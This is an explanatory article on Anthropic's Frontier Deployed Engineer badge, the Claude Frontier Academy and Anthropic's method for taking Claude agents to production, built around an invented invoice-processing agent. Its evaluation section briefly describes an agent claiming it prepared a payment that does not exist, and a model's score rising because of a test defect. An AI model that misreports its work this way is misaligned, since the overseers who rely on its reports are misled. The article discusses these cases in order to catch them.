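# The Frontier Deployed Engineer credential in Anthropic's Claude Frontier Academy

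## What the credential is and how it came about

The Claude Frontier Deployed Engineer (FDE) badge is a professional credential for software engineers who deploy AI systems in businesses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sets the standard, runs the training and will issue the badge. To earn it, engineers must satisfy Anthropic that they can take a use of Claude from an idea to a system that does real work in their own organisation. They do this through the FDE Residency, a four-day course followed by twelve weeks leading a Claude project at their own employer.

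Anthropic announced all this on October 2, 2026, as the first programme of its new Claude Frontier Academy. *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency* (Millward, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN, reported that the residency was in early access, with groups in San Francisco, New York and London, and that the first badges should come in early 2027. Nobody holds the badge as of December 2026, so any description of its quality has to be based on Anthropic's plans.

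### Prototypes and production

Claude is a family of large language models, AI models that learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, reason and produce computer code on request. Most people know it as a chatbot. Businesses also use it to build agents, which are systems in which the model carries out a task over many steps using tools and data. For example, an agent that checks suppliers' invoices might read each new one, find the matching order in the company's records, compare the amounts, and then either prepare the payment or pass the case to a clerk.

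A good engineer can often build a prototype of such an agent quickly. The prototype handles a few dozen sample invoices on one person's computer while its maker watches. In production, the agent does the actual job for actual users, and money moves based on its answers. To get there, the agent needs a connection to the live accounting system, which the security team has to approve. Somebody has to measure how often the agent goes wrong, and on which kinds of invoice, with a test that they can repeat after every change (an evaluation). The clerks now spend the day on the unusual cases, and somebody has to teach them when to overrule the agent.

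Anthropic identified much the same difficulties four months before the Academy opened. Its *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) says that a successful pilot is not yet a system that a business can run on, and that the real work lies in integration, evaluation and "the way people's work evolves". The text also promotes consultancies that sell help with these things, so Anthropic had a commercial interest in the diagnosis. The diagnosis doesn't depend on that interest, though, since an invoice agent that cannot access the invoices is useless however capable the model is.

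The work also requires knowledge of both Claude and the customer's systems, which few people have. Anthropic's engineers, for example, don't know the quirks of a given bank's records, and the bank's own engineers don't know Claude. Steve Corfield, Anthropic's global head of business development and partnerships, told CRN that customers' staff know the systems and the data and understand the constraints (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic’s Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers*). The Academy teaches Claude to people who already have that knowledge.

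### The launch in October 2026

The headline figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026), the launch announcement: a commitment of $100 million, and an aim of training 10,000 Frontier Deployed Engineers by the end of 2027. Anthropic named eight organisations with engineers in the first cohorts. Five are consultancies, of the sort Anthropic calls partners because they deploy Claude for their own clients: Accenture, Bain, Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey. The other three are customers that will use what their engineers build: Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the investment bank Morgan Stanley and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. (CRN's list leaves out McKinsey. All eight appear in the account by Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Commits $100 Million To Train 10,000 AI Engineers*, for India's Free Press Journal.)

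Anthropic says it created the programme because of a shortage of talent. According to its announcement, every large company wants to bring in AI, but people who can make it work inside a real business have become "the hardest talent to find". Anthropic added that at the companies it works with, a small group of highly skilled people produces an outsized share of AI's results. Anthropic is describing its own customers here and has a commercial interest in the claim, since a Claude project that stalls at the prototype stage uses little of the product it sells. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic is investing $100 million to train AI engineers*, reported that the investment aims to widen adoption of Claude products as well as improve customers' skills. This interest does not disprove the shortage, and Anthropic would be unlikely to promise $100 million to relieve one it did not believe in. But its belief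 does not show how many such engineers businesses lack.

Anthropic has not published how it arrived at the figure of 10,000 either. When Millward asked, Corfield gave no calculation. He said that few people combine deep technical understanding with an understanding of business, and complained about other companies' promises to train people by the million. The number seems best read as an indication of scale, far more engineers than Anthropic could send out from its own staff but far fewer than a mass online course would reach.

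Corfield said more specifically that Anthropic was putting the $100 million into the residency. Spread evenly over 10,000 engineers, that comes to $10,000 each for an in-person course and twelve weeks of support from Anthropic's engineers.

Anthropic wrote that it aims to "train" 10,000 people, while Kanchwala wrote that it aims to "certify" them. An engineer has to pass a final assessment to get the badge. Some trainees will presumably leave without one, so 10,000 trained engineers could mean noticeably fewer than 10,000 badges.

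### The Claude Partner Network and its $100 million

Anthropic had been training other companies' staff for some months by then, mostly through consultancies. On March 12, 2026, it launched the Claude Partner Network, which The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network* (2026) described as formalising the company's existing ties with consulting and professional services firms. Members got access to a first technical certification, and Anthropic committed $100 million to this programme, too.

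The $100 million commitments that Anthropic announced in March and October are probably separate. Telecom Live's *Anthropic invests $100 million into Claude AI program* reported that the March commitment was an initial one for 2026, covering training, technical support and joint marketing for partner organisations. Anthropic described its purposes in nearly the same terms in June. CRN's *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push* reported that a "significant portion" would go directly to the partners. By Corfield's account, the October commitment funds a single programme, which admits customers as well as partners and has a target date at the end of 2027. These differences in recipients, purposes and periods suggest two commitments, though this is an inference. Both sums pay for training partners' staff, and the accounting may overlap, so the combined total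 may be less than $200 million.

### Claude certifications, from 10,000 to 175,000

The Partner Network's most visible product has been the Claude certification, which individuals earn by passing an exam. It is easy to confuse with the new badge, but the number of people holding each differs greatly. In June, Anthropic reported that more than 40,000 firms had applied to join the network and more than 10,000 consultants had a certification. It also gave firms a strong reason to want more certified staff through the Services Track, a new system of tiers that ranks partner firms partly by how many certified people they employ. The lowest tier requires at least 10, the middle one 100 and the top one 1,000. Customers can see each firm's tier in a public directory.

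In July the company expanded its exams to four. Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* lists one for people who use Claude on projects, one for developers who build applications with it, and two for architects who design whole systems. Candidates take the supervised exams through the testing company Pearson after an identity check. At the same time, ten of the largest partner firms pledged a total of about 200,000 certified professionals, led by Accenture with 50,000 and PwC with 30,000.

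The counts rose quickly after that. The August figures are from CRN's *Anthropic Hits 85,000 Certifications, Eyes Partner Training Expansion*.

| 2026 | Anthropic's count | Reported spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | more than 10,000 certified consultants | – | Anthropic |
| July | more than 36,000 certified consultants | more than 1,300 organisations | Anthropic |
| Late August | about 85,000 certifications, about 75,000 certified consultants | nearly 2,000 partner companies | CRN |
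| October | more than 175,000 certifications | 46,000 companies | Millward |

The first two rows count people, while the last counts certifications, and one person can hold several. In August there were already about 10,000 more certifications than certified consultants. The meaning of a certification has also changed. In June Anthropic presented it as a sign that the holder had trained to build and deploy Claude in production. Since July the total may also have included people who passed the entry-level exam on everyday use, which is open to consultants and project leads with no engineering background.

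The 46,000 companies in the October row are probably the whole Partner Network, including a great many firms where nobody has passed an exam. About five weeks earlier, the certifications were spread over nearly 2,000 partner companies, and a jump to 46,000 is hard to believe. But Corfield had also told CRN in August that about 42,000 companies had registered as members of the network, and growth from there to 46,000 would be unremarkable.

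Even with these corrections, the growth is very fast, and the tiers probably explain part of it. Anthropic had scheduled a review of firms' standing for October 1, the day before it published the 175,000 figure, so consultancies had a strong reason to get their people through the exams by then. Demand from individuals was also high. Corfield told CRN that an event in Bengaluru meant to certify 5,000 people had a waiting list of 29,000.

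A credential that spreads at this rate becomes less useful to clients deciding which engineer to trust with a difficult project. Geoffroy Pajot, who heads AI partnerships at Capgemini, came close to admitting this in a statement quoted by Millward. He said clients were asking about first-hand knowledge of how to solve real problems, not about certification counts or the volume of training. The badge is Anthropic's attempt at a credential for that knowledge. If Anthropic meets its target exactly and everyone passes, there will be one badge at the end of 2027 for about every seventeen certifications that existed in October 2026.

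### Basecamp and Claude Academy

Basecamp is a short live course between the exams and the residency. The partner version lasts two days, with about two and a half hours of online preparation, and covers Claude's technical foundations and how to sell it. *Partner Basecamp*, Anthropic's course page, promises that participants will leave "demo-ready" and equipped for a conversation with a real customer. This modest promise shows fairly well how far participants still are from the badge, because a demonstration is still a prototype. According to Millward, about 4,000 people had completed Basecamp by October, on a curriculum that Anthropic's own applied AI staff use.

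Claude Academy, despite its similar name, is a separate public website with courses on Claude and on AI in general. Anthropic already offered free self-study courses on an earlier site, which NDTV described as a platform for developers, students, educators and enthusiasts. Anthropic launched Claude Academy in September 2026, and by the start of October the site had 27 courses, 426 lessons and about 8 million visitors, though it is not clear from the visitor count how many people finished a course. Stanford University IT's *Claude Academy*, a short guide for the university's members, notes that every course is free and self-paced and that most end with a quiz and a completion badge. Much of the material is for people who will never write software. Anthropic described lessons on which tasks to give an AI, how carefully to check its work and when to tell colleagues about using it.

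Claude Frontier Academy is the newest of these and the hardest to get into, since an employer has to nominate the engineer. In the interview with Millward, Corfield also used the name more broadly, to cover the online courses, the certifications and the hands-on programmes, calling the Academy "the home for how the world will learn to work with Claude". In that broader sense, the residency is one part of the Academy, and the only part that leads to the Frontier Deployed Engineer badge.

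The Anthropic Residency is separate from the FDE Residency and does not lead to the badge, though both programmes call their participants residents. It is a paid research placement of six weeks to six months for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into research on making AI safe and beneficial. Anthropic (2026) took applications until November 22, and the placement pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Its residents work under an Anthropic mentor on research problems that Anthropic's staff set, while engineers in the FDE Residency stay with their own employer and build something the employer needs.

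Anthropic spent some time preparing the FDE Residency. In late August, Corfield told CRN that a programme was coming for forward-deployed engineers, the industry's older name for software engineers who work inside a customer's organisation. He said millions of people would need training for a workforce that "barely exists today", and that Anthropic meant to build that workforce and set its standard. Kanchwala reported that the company described its target of 10,000 engineers as a first step towards this. Anthropic expects to extend the Academy over time to executives and to knowledge workers such as analysts and lawyers, but its first programme is for senior software engineers who still write code themselves.

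## The skills the standard certifies

As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published its full standard for Frontier Deployed Engineers, so employers can't look up what a badge holder must be able to do, or how well. The public has a few descriptions from executives and Anthropic's statement in the launch announcement that the Academy uses "the same standard of skills as Anthropic's own engineers". The summary at the top of the announcement doesn't list those skills.

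The most specific description comes from Shambhavi, Anthropic's head of go-to-market strategy and operations for partnerships, who spoke to Business Insider in October alongside Corfield. A Chinese technology site covered the interview in IT之家's *Anthropic斥资1亿美元培养前沿部署工程师，聚焦五大人才特质* (2026). By its account, Shambhavi said that a good Frontier Deployed Engineer knows agent systems, is good at solving problems, communicates very well and is an experienced engineer with strong technical skills. Corfield added intense curiosity. (These labels come by way of Chinese, so the English wording may have been slightly different.)

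Corfield had divided the skills differently when he spoke to Millward at the launch. He said the role combines deep technical understanding, an understanding of business, and what he called frontier skills, meaning the ability to take the newest AI and do something transformational with it. Engineers must already have the technical and business understanding, and the Academy develops the frontier skills. So the badge will also certify technical and business understanding that Anthropic selected for but did not teach.

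Corfield's and Shambhavi's lists don't quite match. Shambhavi left out business understanding, though it's hard to solve a company's problems without it. Neither mentioned security, but Millward reported that engineers in the residency learn to take a project through a security review. Both executives were speaking in interviews, so their lists are probably incomplete outlines of the standard.

### Knowledge of agents and experienced engineering

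Much of the skill in building an agent is deciding what to leave to the model. The invoice agent needs a model to read a scanned invoice in an unfamiliar layout, but ordinary code can compare two amounts more cheaply and reliably. The engineer also has to choose the agent's tools and decide what happens when two orders match the same invoice. For example, the agent should probably be able to look up a supplier's bank details but not change them.

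An engineer would give good evidence of this knowledge by testing the agent on invoices not used to build it and sorting the errors by kind. Another sign is a habit of reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, because an agent can reach the right answer by a bad method. For example, an agent that matches invoices to orders by amount alone will score well until two suppliers bill for the same sum.

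A short demonstration is much weaker evidence than an evaluation, because the engineer can pick invoices that work. An evaluation can mislead too, if its author keeps adjusting the agent until it passes the same fifty cases and then reports a perfect score. A sceptical manager could avoid both problems by testing the agent on invoices the engineer has never seen.

Experienced engineering covers the rest of the system. Somebody has to decide who may see the agent's records, what the agent does if the accounting system goes down on the last day of the month, and how to reverse a wrong payment. People mostly learn to ask such questions by running systems that failed, so an engineer's account of a past failure and what they changed afterwards is useful evidence. Years on a CV are weaker evidence, and so is a code sample, because Claude can now write decent code for somebody who does not understand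 it. Asking the engineer to find a fault in the code, or to change it on the spot, would be a harder test to fake.

Anthropic's own workplace gives some idea of how this experience is changing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff responded by monitoring the agents and building tools to show what the agents were doing. This work is still engineering, but much of it is deciding what a person needs to check.

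The same research found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise in a field and implementation. Coding still matters, but it carries less relative weight. IT之家 reported that Anthropic is still refining its assessments for the residency, and that Shambhavi expects them to test programming, communication and problem solving.

### Problem solving, communication and curiosity

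Problem solving in this job begins with finding the cause of a problem before building anything, because an engineer can build a very good agent that solves the wrong problem. Suppose a finance director asks for an agent because suppliers wait too long to be paid. The engineer finds that most of the delay comes from invoices without an order number. A required field on the supplier's form might fix that in an afternoon, without AI.

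The best description of how this looks from outside is in an advertisement for another Anthropic programme, Claude Corps, whose members build tools inside an organisation and later hand them over. Rutgers' *Claude Corps*, a listing on the university's jobs site, asks members to catch their own wrong answers and to tell a stakeholder "we shouldn't build that" when it is true. Anthropic has not said that it holds Frontier Deployed Engineers to the same tests, but those tests would suit the role.

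Refusals of this kind rarely appear on a CV, so stories of successful projects are a poor guide to an engineer's problem-solving skill. The engineer may have picked an easy problem or inherited one that a colleague had half solved, and most decisions look deliberate in hindsight. An interviewer would learn more by asking which options the engineer rejected and what evidence would have changed their mind.

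Shambhavi considered communication particularly important because, according to IT之家, companies are now trying to rebuild whole workflows around agents, and someone who handles people well can make a large difference in that work. With the invoice agent, the engineer has to get the clerks to describe how they deal with a disputed bill in practice, which may differ from the written procedure. The clerks may suspect that the agent will take their jobs, and they have little reason to be frank with its builder. The engineer must also explain to the finance director that an agent with a 2% error rate will get about 200 of every 10,000 invoices wrong.

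Fluent speech and good slides show only part of this ability, and Claude can help make the slides. What happens after the engineer leaves is more informative. The Claude Corps listing applies this test by defining the job as finished "when someone else can own it". Members are supposed to sit with their successor, watch that person break the tool, and write a manual for running it. They are also supposed to turn three or four colleagues into the people others ask about AI. A reviewer could check most of this by talking only to the colleagues.

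Curiosity is the vaguest of the five abilities. Corfield said that everybody at Anthropic talks about it, but that doesn't help an outsider much in recognising it. Shibu reported in Entrepreneur that Boris Cherny, a leader at Anthropic, looks for it in engineering candidates' "side quests", meaning self-driven hobbies and weekend projects. His example was a person who is really into making kombucha.

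Weekend projects seem a weak test of curiosity for a credential. A candidate who has read the interview can start brewing kombucha just to pass, and a parent of small children may be very curious but have no weekend projects. For a Frontier Deployed Engineer, curiosity about the work would matter more. For example, an engineer might notice that the agent fails mostly on Danish invoices and spend an hour finding out why, even though the overall score is already good enough. This kind of curiosity is also fairly hard to fake over twelve weeks, because it keeps producing findings that nobody asked for.

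### Comparison with Anthropic's own engineers

The announcement's summary doesn't specify which of Anthropic's many kinds of engineer set the standard. The obvious counterparts are the forward-deployed engineers on the company's Applied AI team. Shambhavi made this comparison in the Business Insider interview, saying that these engineers deal every day with the problems that residents will face. Anthropic's forward-deployed engineers do a different job from the people who build Claude, and the company's careers site lists their posts under sales.

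Two Anthropic job advertisements from around January 2026 describe what the company wanted from such staff. *Forward Deployed Engineer* is for the role itself, while *Product Engineer, Applied AI, Digital Natives Business* is for a more advisory job helping technology companies build Claude into their own products. In both, Anthropic asked for at least four years' experience, strong programming skills and a record of putting language models into production.

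The first advertisement also names three things that its engineers build for customers:

- Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are programs that connect agents to outside tools and data in a standard way. One might let the invoice agent search the company's orders.
- Sub-agents are helpers to which a main agent hands part of a task, such as checking whether a supplier's bank details have recently changed.
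- Agent skills are packages of instructions and files that an agent loads when it needs them, for example the company's rules on who may approve a large payment.

| | Anthropic's advertisement for its own forward-deployed engineers | Anthropic's public description of the residency |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | At least four years in a technical, customer-facing role, or as a software engineer with consulting experience | Senior software engineers, with no published number of years |
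| Languages | Python, ideally with another such as TypeScript or Java | None named |
| Language models | Production experience, including agents and evaluations | Experience of building with language models, though not necessarily agents |
| Output | Production applications, MCP servers, sub-agents and agent skills | A named Claude project at the engineer's own employer |
| Work with people | Finding out what customers need, with 25–50% of the time spent travelling | Communication, and helping others to adopt AI |

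The clearest gap is in experience with agents. Anthropic wanted its own recruits to have developed agents already, while an engineer can enter the residency without having built one. The claim of a common standard could still be true, because engineers earn the badge at the end of their training, while the advertisement describes recruits on their first day. Anthropic also encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every qualification. But for the claim to hold, four days and one twelve-week project must make up for what could be years of practice.

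That is plausible for some engineers. A senior engineer at Morgan Stanley, who already knows the bank, might well lead one project there as ably as an engineer from Anthropic. The same engineer is much less likely to be able to do this at a hospital or a shipping company, as Anthropic's own staff must when they change customers. Engineers from Accenture or Deloitte should have less trouble, because they regularly move between clients.

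The advertisements are also nearly a year old, and if Wilmers and colleagues are right about judgment and autonomy, Anthropic's priorities have changed since then. *Anthropic Forward Deployed Engineer jobs*, a profile of the role on the careers site Exponent, dates the team's launch to the autumn of 2025 and listed its hiring as paused in July 2026. Exponent estimates that the job is roughly 40% building software, 30% designing systems and 30% finding out what customers need. The estimate comes from outside the company, but it fits Shambhavi's emphasis on communication.

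Other statements about the programme are similar but weaker. In Kanchwala's report, Corfield says the Academy trains people "the way our own engineers learn", which describes the teaching method. Ram Ramalingam, who leads software and platform engineering at Accenture, told CRN that the residency mirrors Anthropic's own definition of the role, because it assesses engineers on a simulated deployment rather than on separate technical skills. A course could fit both descriptions and still produce engineers well below the level of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could support the stronger claim by having its own engineers take the final assessment and publishing their results.

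### Skills specific to Claude and skills that carry over

Both job advertisements ask for experience with language models in general, including prompt engineering (writing a model's instructions), agents and evaluations, but neither lists experience with Claude as a qualification. Anthropic evidently believes that a good engineer can learn Claude on the job. Corfield's account of the Academy reflects the same belief. He says engineers arrive with most of the general skills and the programme will "Claude-ify" the rest.

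If the company with the invoice agent replaced Claude with a rival's model, the engineer would still need the test invoices and their correct answers to find out whether the new model was better. Most of the clerks' training would still apply. The MCP server that searches the orders would also remain useful, because OpenAI and Google have adopted the protocol, which Anthropic introduced. Splitting a job among sub-agents is also a general technique.

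The engineer would have to redo other work, including rewriting at least some of the instructions and working out which of the rival's models is cheap enough for routine invoices. Any feature that exists only in Anthropic's products would need a substitute. The security team would want to examine the new supplier, though the engineer would already know what the team was likely to ask.

Knowledge of how a model fails belongs partly in each category. One version of Claude might tend to guess a missing order number instead of leaving the field blank. Knowing this is useful only while the company uses that version, but an engineer who has been misled by it once will check for the same fault in any other model.

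These engineers are effective partly because of what they know about their employer, rather than about Claude or AI, such as which database has the correct supplier addresses or which manager can approve a change in a day. Corfield praised this knowledge in customers' staff. It loses much of its value when the engineer changes jobs, but the engineer keeps the badge, and someone at the new employer could easily read it as proof of general business understanding.

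The skills specific to Claude will probably go out of date fastest. In its job advertisements, Anthropic asks its own staff to keep up with what models can do and how to build with them. Corfield told Millward that the residency "isn't one and done" because the technology keeps changing. A badge holder who stopped learning in 2027 would still know how to question a clerk or design an evaluation several years later, but might be out of date on Claude within months.

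## How an engineer takes a Claude agent from idea to production

In December 2026 Anthropic published the method its forward-deployed engineers follow with customers in *How Anthropic's engineers turn ideas into AI agents*, an article in the series Notes from the Field. Anthropic (2026) divides the work into five phases and 13 steps, and says it wants companies to run the process with their own technical and business staff.

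Anthropic says the Academy uses the same skill standard it sets for its own engineers, so the way those engineers work is a good guide to the job the badge should certify. But the Academy has not published this method as a syllabus, and residents may learn something different in the course's simulated deployment and afterwards.

The five phases are prioritising the use case; discovery and design; building and evaluating the agent and proving it in production; going live; and sustaining it. The invoice agent is an example for all five. The company that wants it is invented, and its numbers are illustrative.

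### Why prototypes stall

According to Anthropic, a company can now build a working prototype in days, but getting it into production takes much longer, especially in regulated industries. Most of that time goes to work surrounding the agent. Anthropic names three problems that tend to surface late: gaps in data access, acceptance criteria that keep changing, and a first security review in the week before launch.

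All three could easily happen to the invoice agent. The owner of the accounting system has a two-month queue for access requests. In spring the finance director wanted an agent "about as good as the clerks", but now wants no mistakes after seeing it make one bad payment in a demonstration. Then the security team looks at the agent for the first time and finds that its account can change suppliers' bank details. An engineer could have discovered each of these in the first week by asking the right person.

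Anthropic doesn't say how many prototypes stall or for how long, but independent research supports the general picture. *5 'heavy lifts' of deploying AI agents*, Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes how researchers from ten institutions studied an agent's deployment in a clinical setting. They concluded that organisations should expect roughly four hours of implementation for every hour spent perfecting the model. A clinic is an unusually demanding place to install software, so the ratio may be lower in a finance department, though the researchers meant their lessons for any sector.

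In August, Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* also criticized slow approvals in software generally, arguing that companies now write code very quickly with AI but keep the same approval gates, reviews and handoffs, which stall the gains. Anthropic sells the tool that writes the code, so it has an interest in this view. The December method is more favorable to approvals. It lists sign-off from risk and compliance staff as something a team needs, and says the problem is finding out their requirements late.

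### Phase 1: prioritise the use case

The first phase begins with a proposal and ends with a decision on whether to build. Anthropic's engineers ask whether the work is "agent-shaped", whether an agent for it is worth building, and whether the organisation is ready to build one.

Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* suggests that agents suit complex processes with many steps, where nobody can set the path in advance. Much office work doesn't fit this description. Salesforce, which has its own six-phase method for agents, recommends ordinary code for generating an invoice, because the task requires complete accuracy and no creativity. Reading other companies' invoices is messier. Suppose a company receives 16,000 a month, of which 6,000 arrive as data files with a valid order number. Ordinary code can match those. The other 10,000 are scans and PDFs in hundreds of layouts, often with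 something missing, and these might justify an agent. Anthropic's guide for enterprises likewise recommends starting with the simplest possible solution and adding complexity only when needed.

The guide also calls for specific measures of success and a return the company can quantify. The clerks, who cost $30 an hour, spend an average of six minutes on each of the 10,000 invoices, or 1,000 hours a month. If the agent could handle 70% of the invoices alone, it would save 700 hours a month, worth $21,000. Running it would cost about $2,000, for a net saving of about $19,000 a month.

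The cost of building the agent is easier to get wrong. An engineer who expects to spend 150 hours on the agent itself, at $150 an hour, might ask for $22,500 and promise to recover it in five or six weeks. If each of those hours requires four more hours of implementation, the project takes 750 hours and costs $112,500, and the company needs about six months to recover the money. That is still a good investment, but a manager who approved the first figure may well cancel the project halfway through.

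Readiness depends mostly on other people's time and permission. Anthropic says a team needs access to the systems that the agent reads from and writes to, experts to review its outputs, and sign-off from whoever is responsible if something goes wrong. For the invoice agent, the team needs access from the owner of the accounting system, two senior clerks to review outputs for several hours a week, and sign-off from a named person in the risk department. If the clerks are busy with the annual accounts until March, the company should probably wait until then.

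### Phase 2: discover and design

In the second phase, the engineer finds out how people do the work today, then designs the agent, chooses the platform it will run on and sets the acceptance criteria. These criteria are the results the agent must achieve before the company will rely on it.

Discovery should produce facts that were missing from the proposal. By sitting with the clerks, the engineer learns that they call one warehouse before paying certain bills because its delivery records are always late, a step the written procedure doesn't mention. Past corrections show that the clerks pay about 0.5% of invoices wrongly, for example by paying a bill twice. Each mistake costs an average of $150 in staff time and unrecovered money. Sending an invoice to a clerk unnecessarily takes only six minutes of staff time, which costs $3.

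#### The agent's structure

Judging by Anthropic's recent advice, the most common design error is building too much. *Building agents* (2026) describes large companies that give each team or type of problem its own sub-agent, so that the system copies the organisation chart. Another common proposal uses a classifier to identify what the user wants, a fixed series of reasoning steps, separate branches for different users and a coordinator on top. Anthropic's engineers often reply that the model no longer needs most of this structure. One clear set of instructions, four or five simple data tools and firm limits on the output would handle most of the work.

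The extra structure causes several problems. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German trade report on the same advice, explains that agents hand work to each other as summaries, which lose details. One sub-agent might read an invoice and pass on the supplier and the amount, but leave out a handwritten note that the bill replaces an earlier one. Teams also tend to test only their own sub-agent, so nobody measures whether the company pays the right bills.

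The evidence for the simpler design comes from Anthropic, which reports that in several comparisons, a single agent that loads skills when it needs them frequently did better than a team of sub-agents, and often cost less and answered faster. KIberblick mentions a customer whose agent became about twice as fast, but notes that Anthropic doesn't name its customers, so outsiders can't check the claim. Anthropic still recommends sub-agents for some jobs, such as verification, tasks that have to run in parallel, and cases where a single agent measurably gets worse because it has too much text to keep track of. But the emphasis has changed since January, when Anthropic's job advertisement listed sub-agents among the things its engineers build for customers.

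The invoice agent needs only four data tools, to look up orders, deliveries, suppliers and past payments. The engineer also adds ordinary code that blocks any payment to a bank account not already on the supplier's record. A forged invoice might lead the model to attempt a payment to a new account, but the code would still block it.

#### The acceptance criteria

An agent that prepares 7,000 payments a month with 98% accuracy gets 140 of them wrong. At $150 each, those mistakes cost $21,000, as much as the agent saves in clerks' time. The clerks would have made about 35 of those mistakes themselves, so the project would still come out ahead by a little over $3,000 a month after running costs. At that rate, the company would need almost three years to recover the cost of building the agent.

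The company therefore sets the limit for wrong payments at 0.5%, the clerks' rate. It also requires the agent to handle at least 70% of invoices alone, since it could otherwise avoid wrong payments by referring every invoice to a clerk. The agent must never pay an unknown bank account, and when it refers an invoice, its note must give the clerk the right reason at least 95% of the time.

The finance director, the head clerk and the risk department all agree to these figures in writing before anyone builds the agent. This is the best protection against the launch requirements changing later. Anthropic notes that different groups often have different expectations of the agent and of the evidence they need before launch. Those differences are much easier to settle before anyone has spent six months on the project. The engineer should also show the design to the security team at this point, when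 removing the agent's permission to edit bank details takes an afternoon.

### Phase 3: build and evaluate

The third phase starts with a design and a set of criteria, and should end with an agent that has met those criteria on live work. The engineer first builds a prototype, which is now often the quickest part, and then builds the evaluation.

An evaluation is a collection of tasks, each with a fixed input and a definition of success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores it a grader. The article distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome, the state of the world at the end. An invoice agent might finish by announcing that it has prepared a payment when the accounting system contains none, so the grader should check the accounting system.

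#### Choosing the test cases

Anthropic finds that many teams put off evaluations because they think they need hundreds of tasks, and recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Early changes to an agent usually have large effects, which a small test can detect. The invoice engineer starts with 40 tasks and later expands to 400, all drawn from the past year's invoices.

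The 400 have to include plenty of ordinary invoices that the agent should simply pay. If every case had something wrong with it, an agent that referred everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with web search, where it had to test Claude both on questions that it should search for and on questions that it should answer from memory, and needed many rounds to get the balance right.

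A good task is also one on which two experts would reach the same verdict. Suppose the two senior clerks judge the 400 invoices separately and disagree on 23. No agent can be reliably right about those 23 until somebody settles the company's policy. Evaluations often expose gaps like this in the rules people have been following.

The choice of cases can also distort the result. Martin (2026), in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* on Anthropic's developer blog, warns against picking cases because today's model fails them. Such a test measures one model's particular weaknesses, which the next model may not share. Martin recommends known failures from real use and cases that a person judged hard for a reason they can state. This fits reasonably well with the advice to start from real failures, if those failures come from the company's work and not from searching for things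 that confuse the model.

Anthropic has automated some of this with a tool that interviews the engineer and builds the evaluation. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026), an outside expert, describes trying it with a colleague on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant. The tool asked them to choose a failure to test from a menu before they had read the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the failure was real or important. Husain argues that people should look at the data first. He sells a course on evaluations, but his objection is sound, because an engineer who let Claude guess what goes wrong with invoices would probably never have heard about the warehouse.

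#### Choosing the graders

The choice of grader depends on the output. According to Martin, Anthropic's tool proposes the cheapest grader that works. Ordinary code can check whether the agent chose the right order and amount. The note to the clerk has many acceptable wordings, so a second AI model can judge it against a list of true-or-false claims, such as "names the missing document". Martin advises against using a scale of one to five, and against using the model under test as its own judge. People then have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts, because the judge can also be wrong.

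Anthropic advises engineers to grade what the agent produced rather than the exact steps it took, because agents often find good methods nobody expected.

Reading transcripts helps catch the bad methods and also exposes faults in the test. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, scored 42% on the research benchmark CORE-Bench until an Anthropic researcher found faults in the test. For example, the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. The score rose to 95% with those faults fixed and a less restrictive setup for the agent.

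A fault in a test can also make a model look better than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how an Anthropic engineer, Buleandra, measured a large improvement in a newer model and was about to report it to the company's researchers. The transcripts showed that the newer model tended to limit the number of rows it requested from a database, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Once Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

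The invoice engineer could make this kind of mistake by not resetting the test accounting system between trials. The agent would then find the previous trial's payment among the supplier's past payments and copy it.

#### Improving the agent

With a working evaluation, the engineer can improve the agent by changing one thing, rerunning the test and keeping the change if it helps. Engineers call this hillclimbing. Martin recommends holding some cases back to catch overfitting, where the agent gets better at the test cases but not at the job. The invoice engineer works on 300 invoices and holds back 100.

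| Version of the agent (illustrative) | Right decisions on 300 working cases | Right decisions on 100 held-back cases |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype | 246 (82%) | 81 |
| Searches by supplier and date if the order number is missing | 270 (90%) | 89 |
| Also refers the invoice if two orders match | 285 (95%) | 94 |
| Also follows special instructions for twelve suppliers | 294 (98%) | 93 |

The first two changes help about equally on both sets. The third helps only on the working cases, because the engineer wrote the special instructions after studying those twelve suppliers' mistakes. The engineer removes those instructions and keeps the version with 94.

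All six of that version's errors on the held-back cases were unnecessary referrals. It prepared 70 payments correctly, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the agent meets the 0.5% limit. An agent that paid 2% of invoices wrongly would still have about a one in four chance of preparing 70 payments without a mistake.

The same agent can also give different answers to the same invoice on different days. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). At that rate, an agent processing a supplier's monthly bills would make at least one mistake in most quarters. So the engineer runs each case several times and counts how many cases the agent gets right every time.

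A test for improving an agent differs from a test for approving it. Martin wants even the best model to score well below 100%, to leave room to see progress, while a risk department would be alarmed by an agent that fails a third of its cases. Teams usually keep two sets of tests for this reason. Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression evaluations, which cover tasks the agent can already do and should stay close to 100%. Cases move from the capability set to the regression set as the agent masters them.

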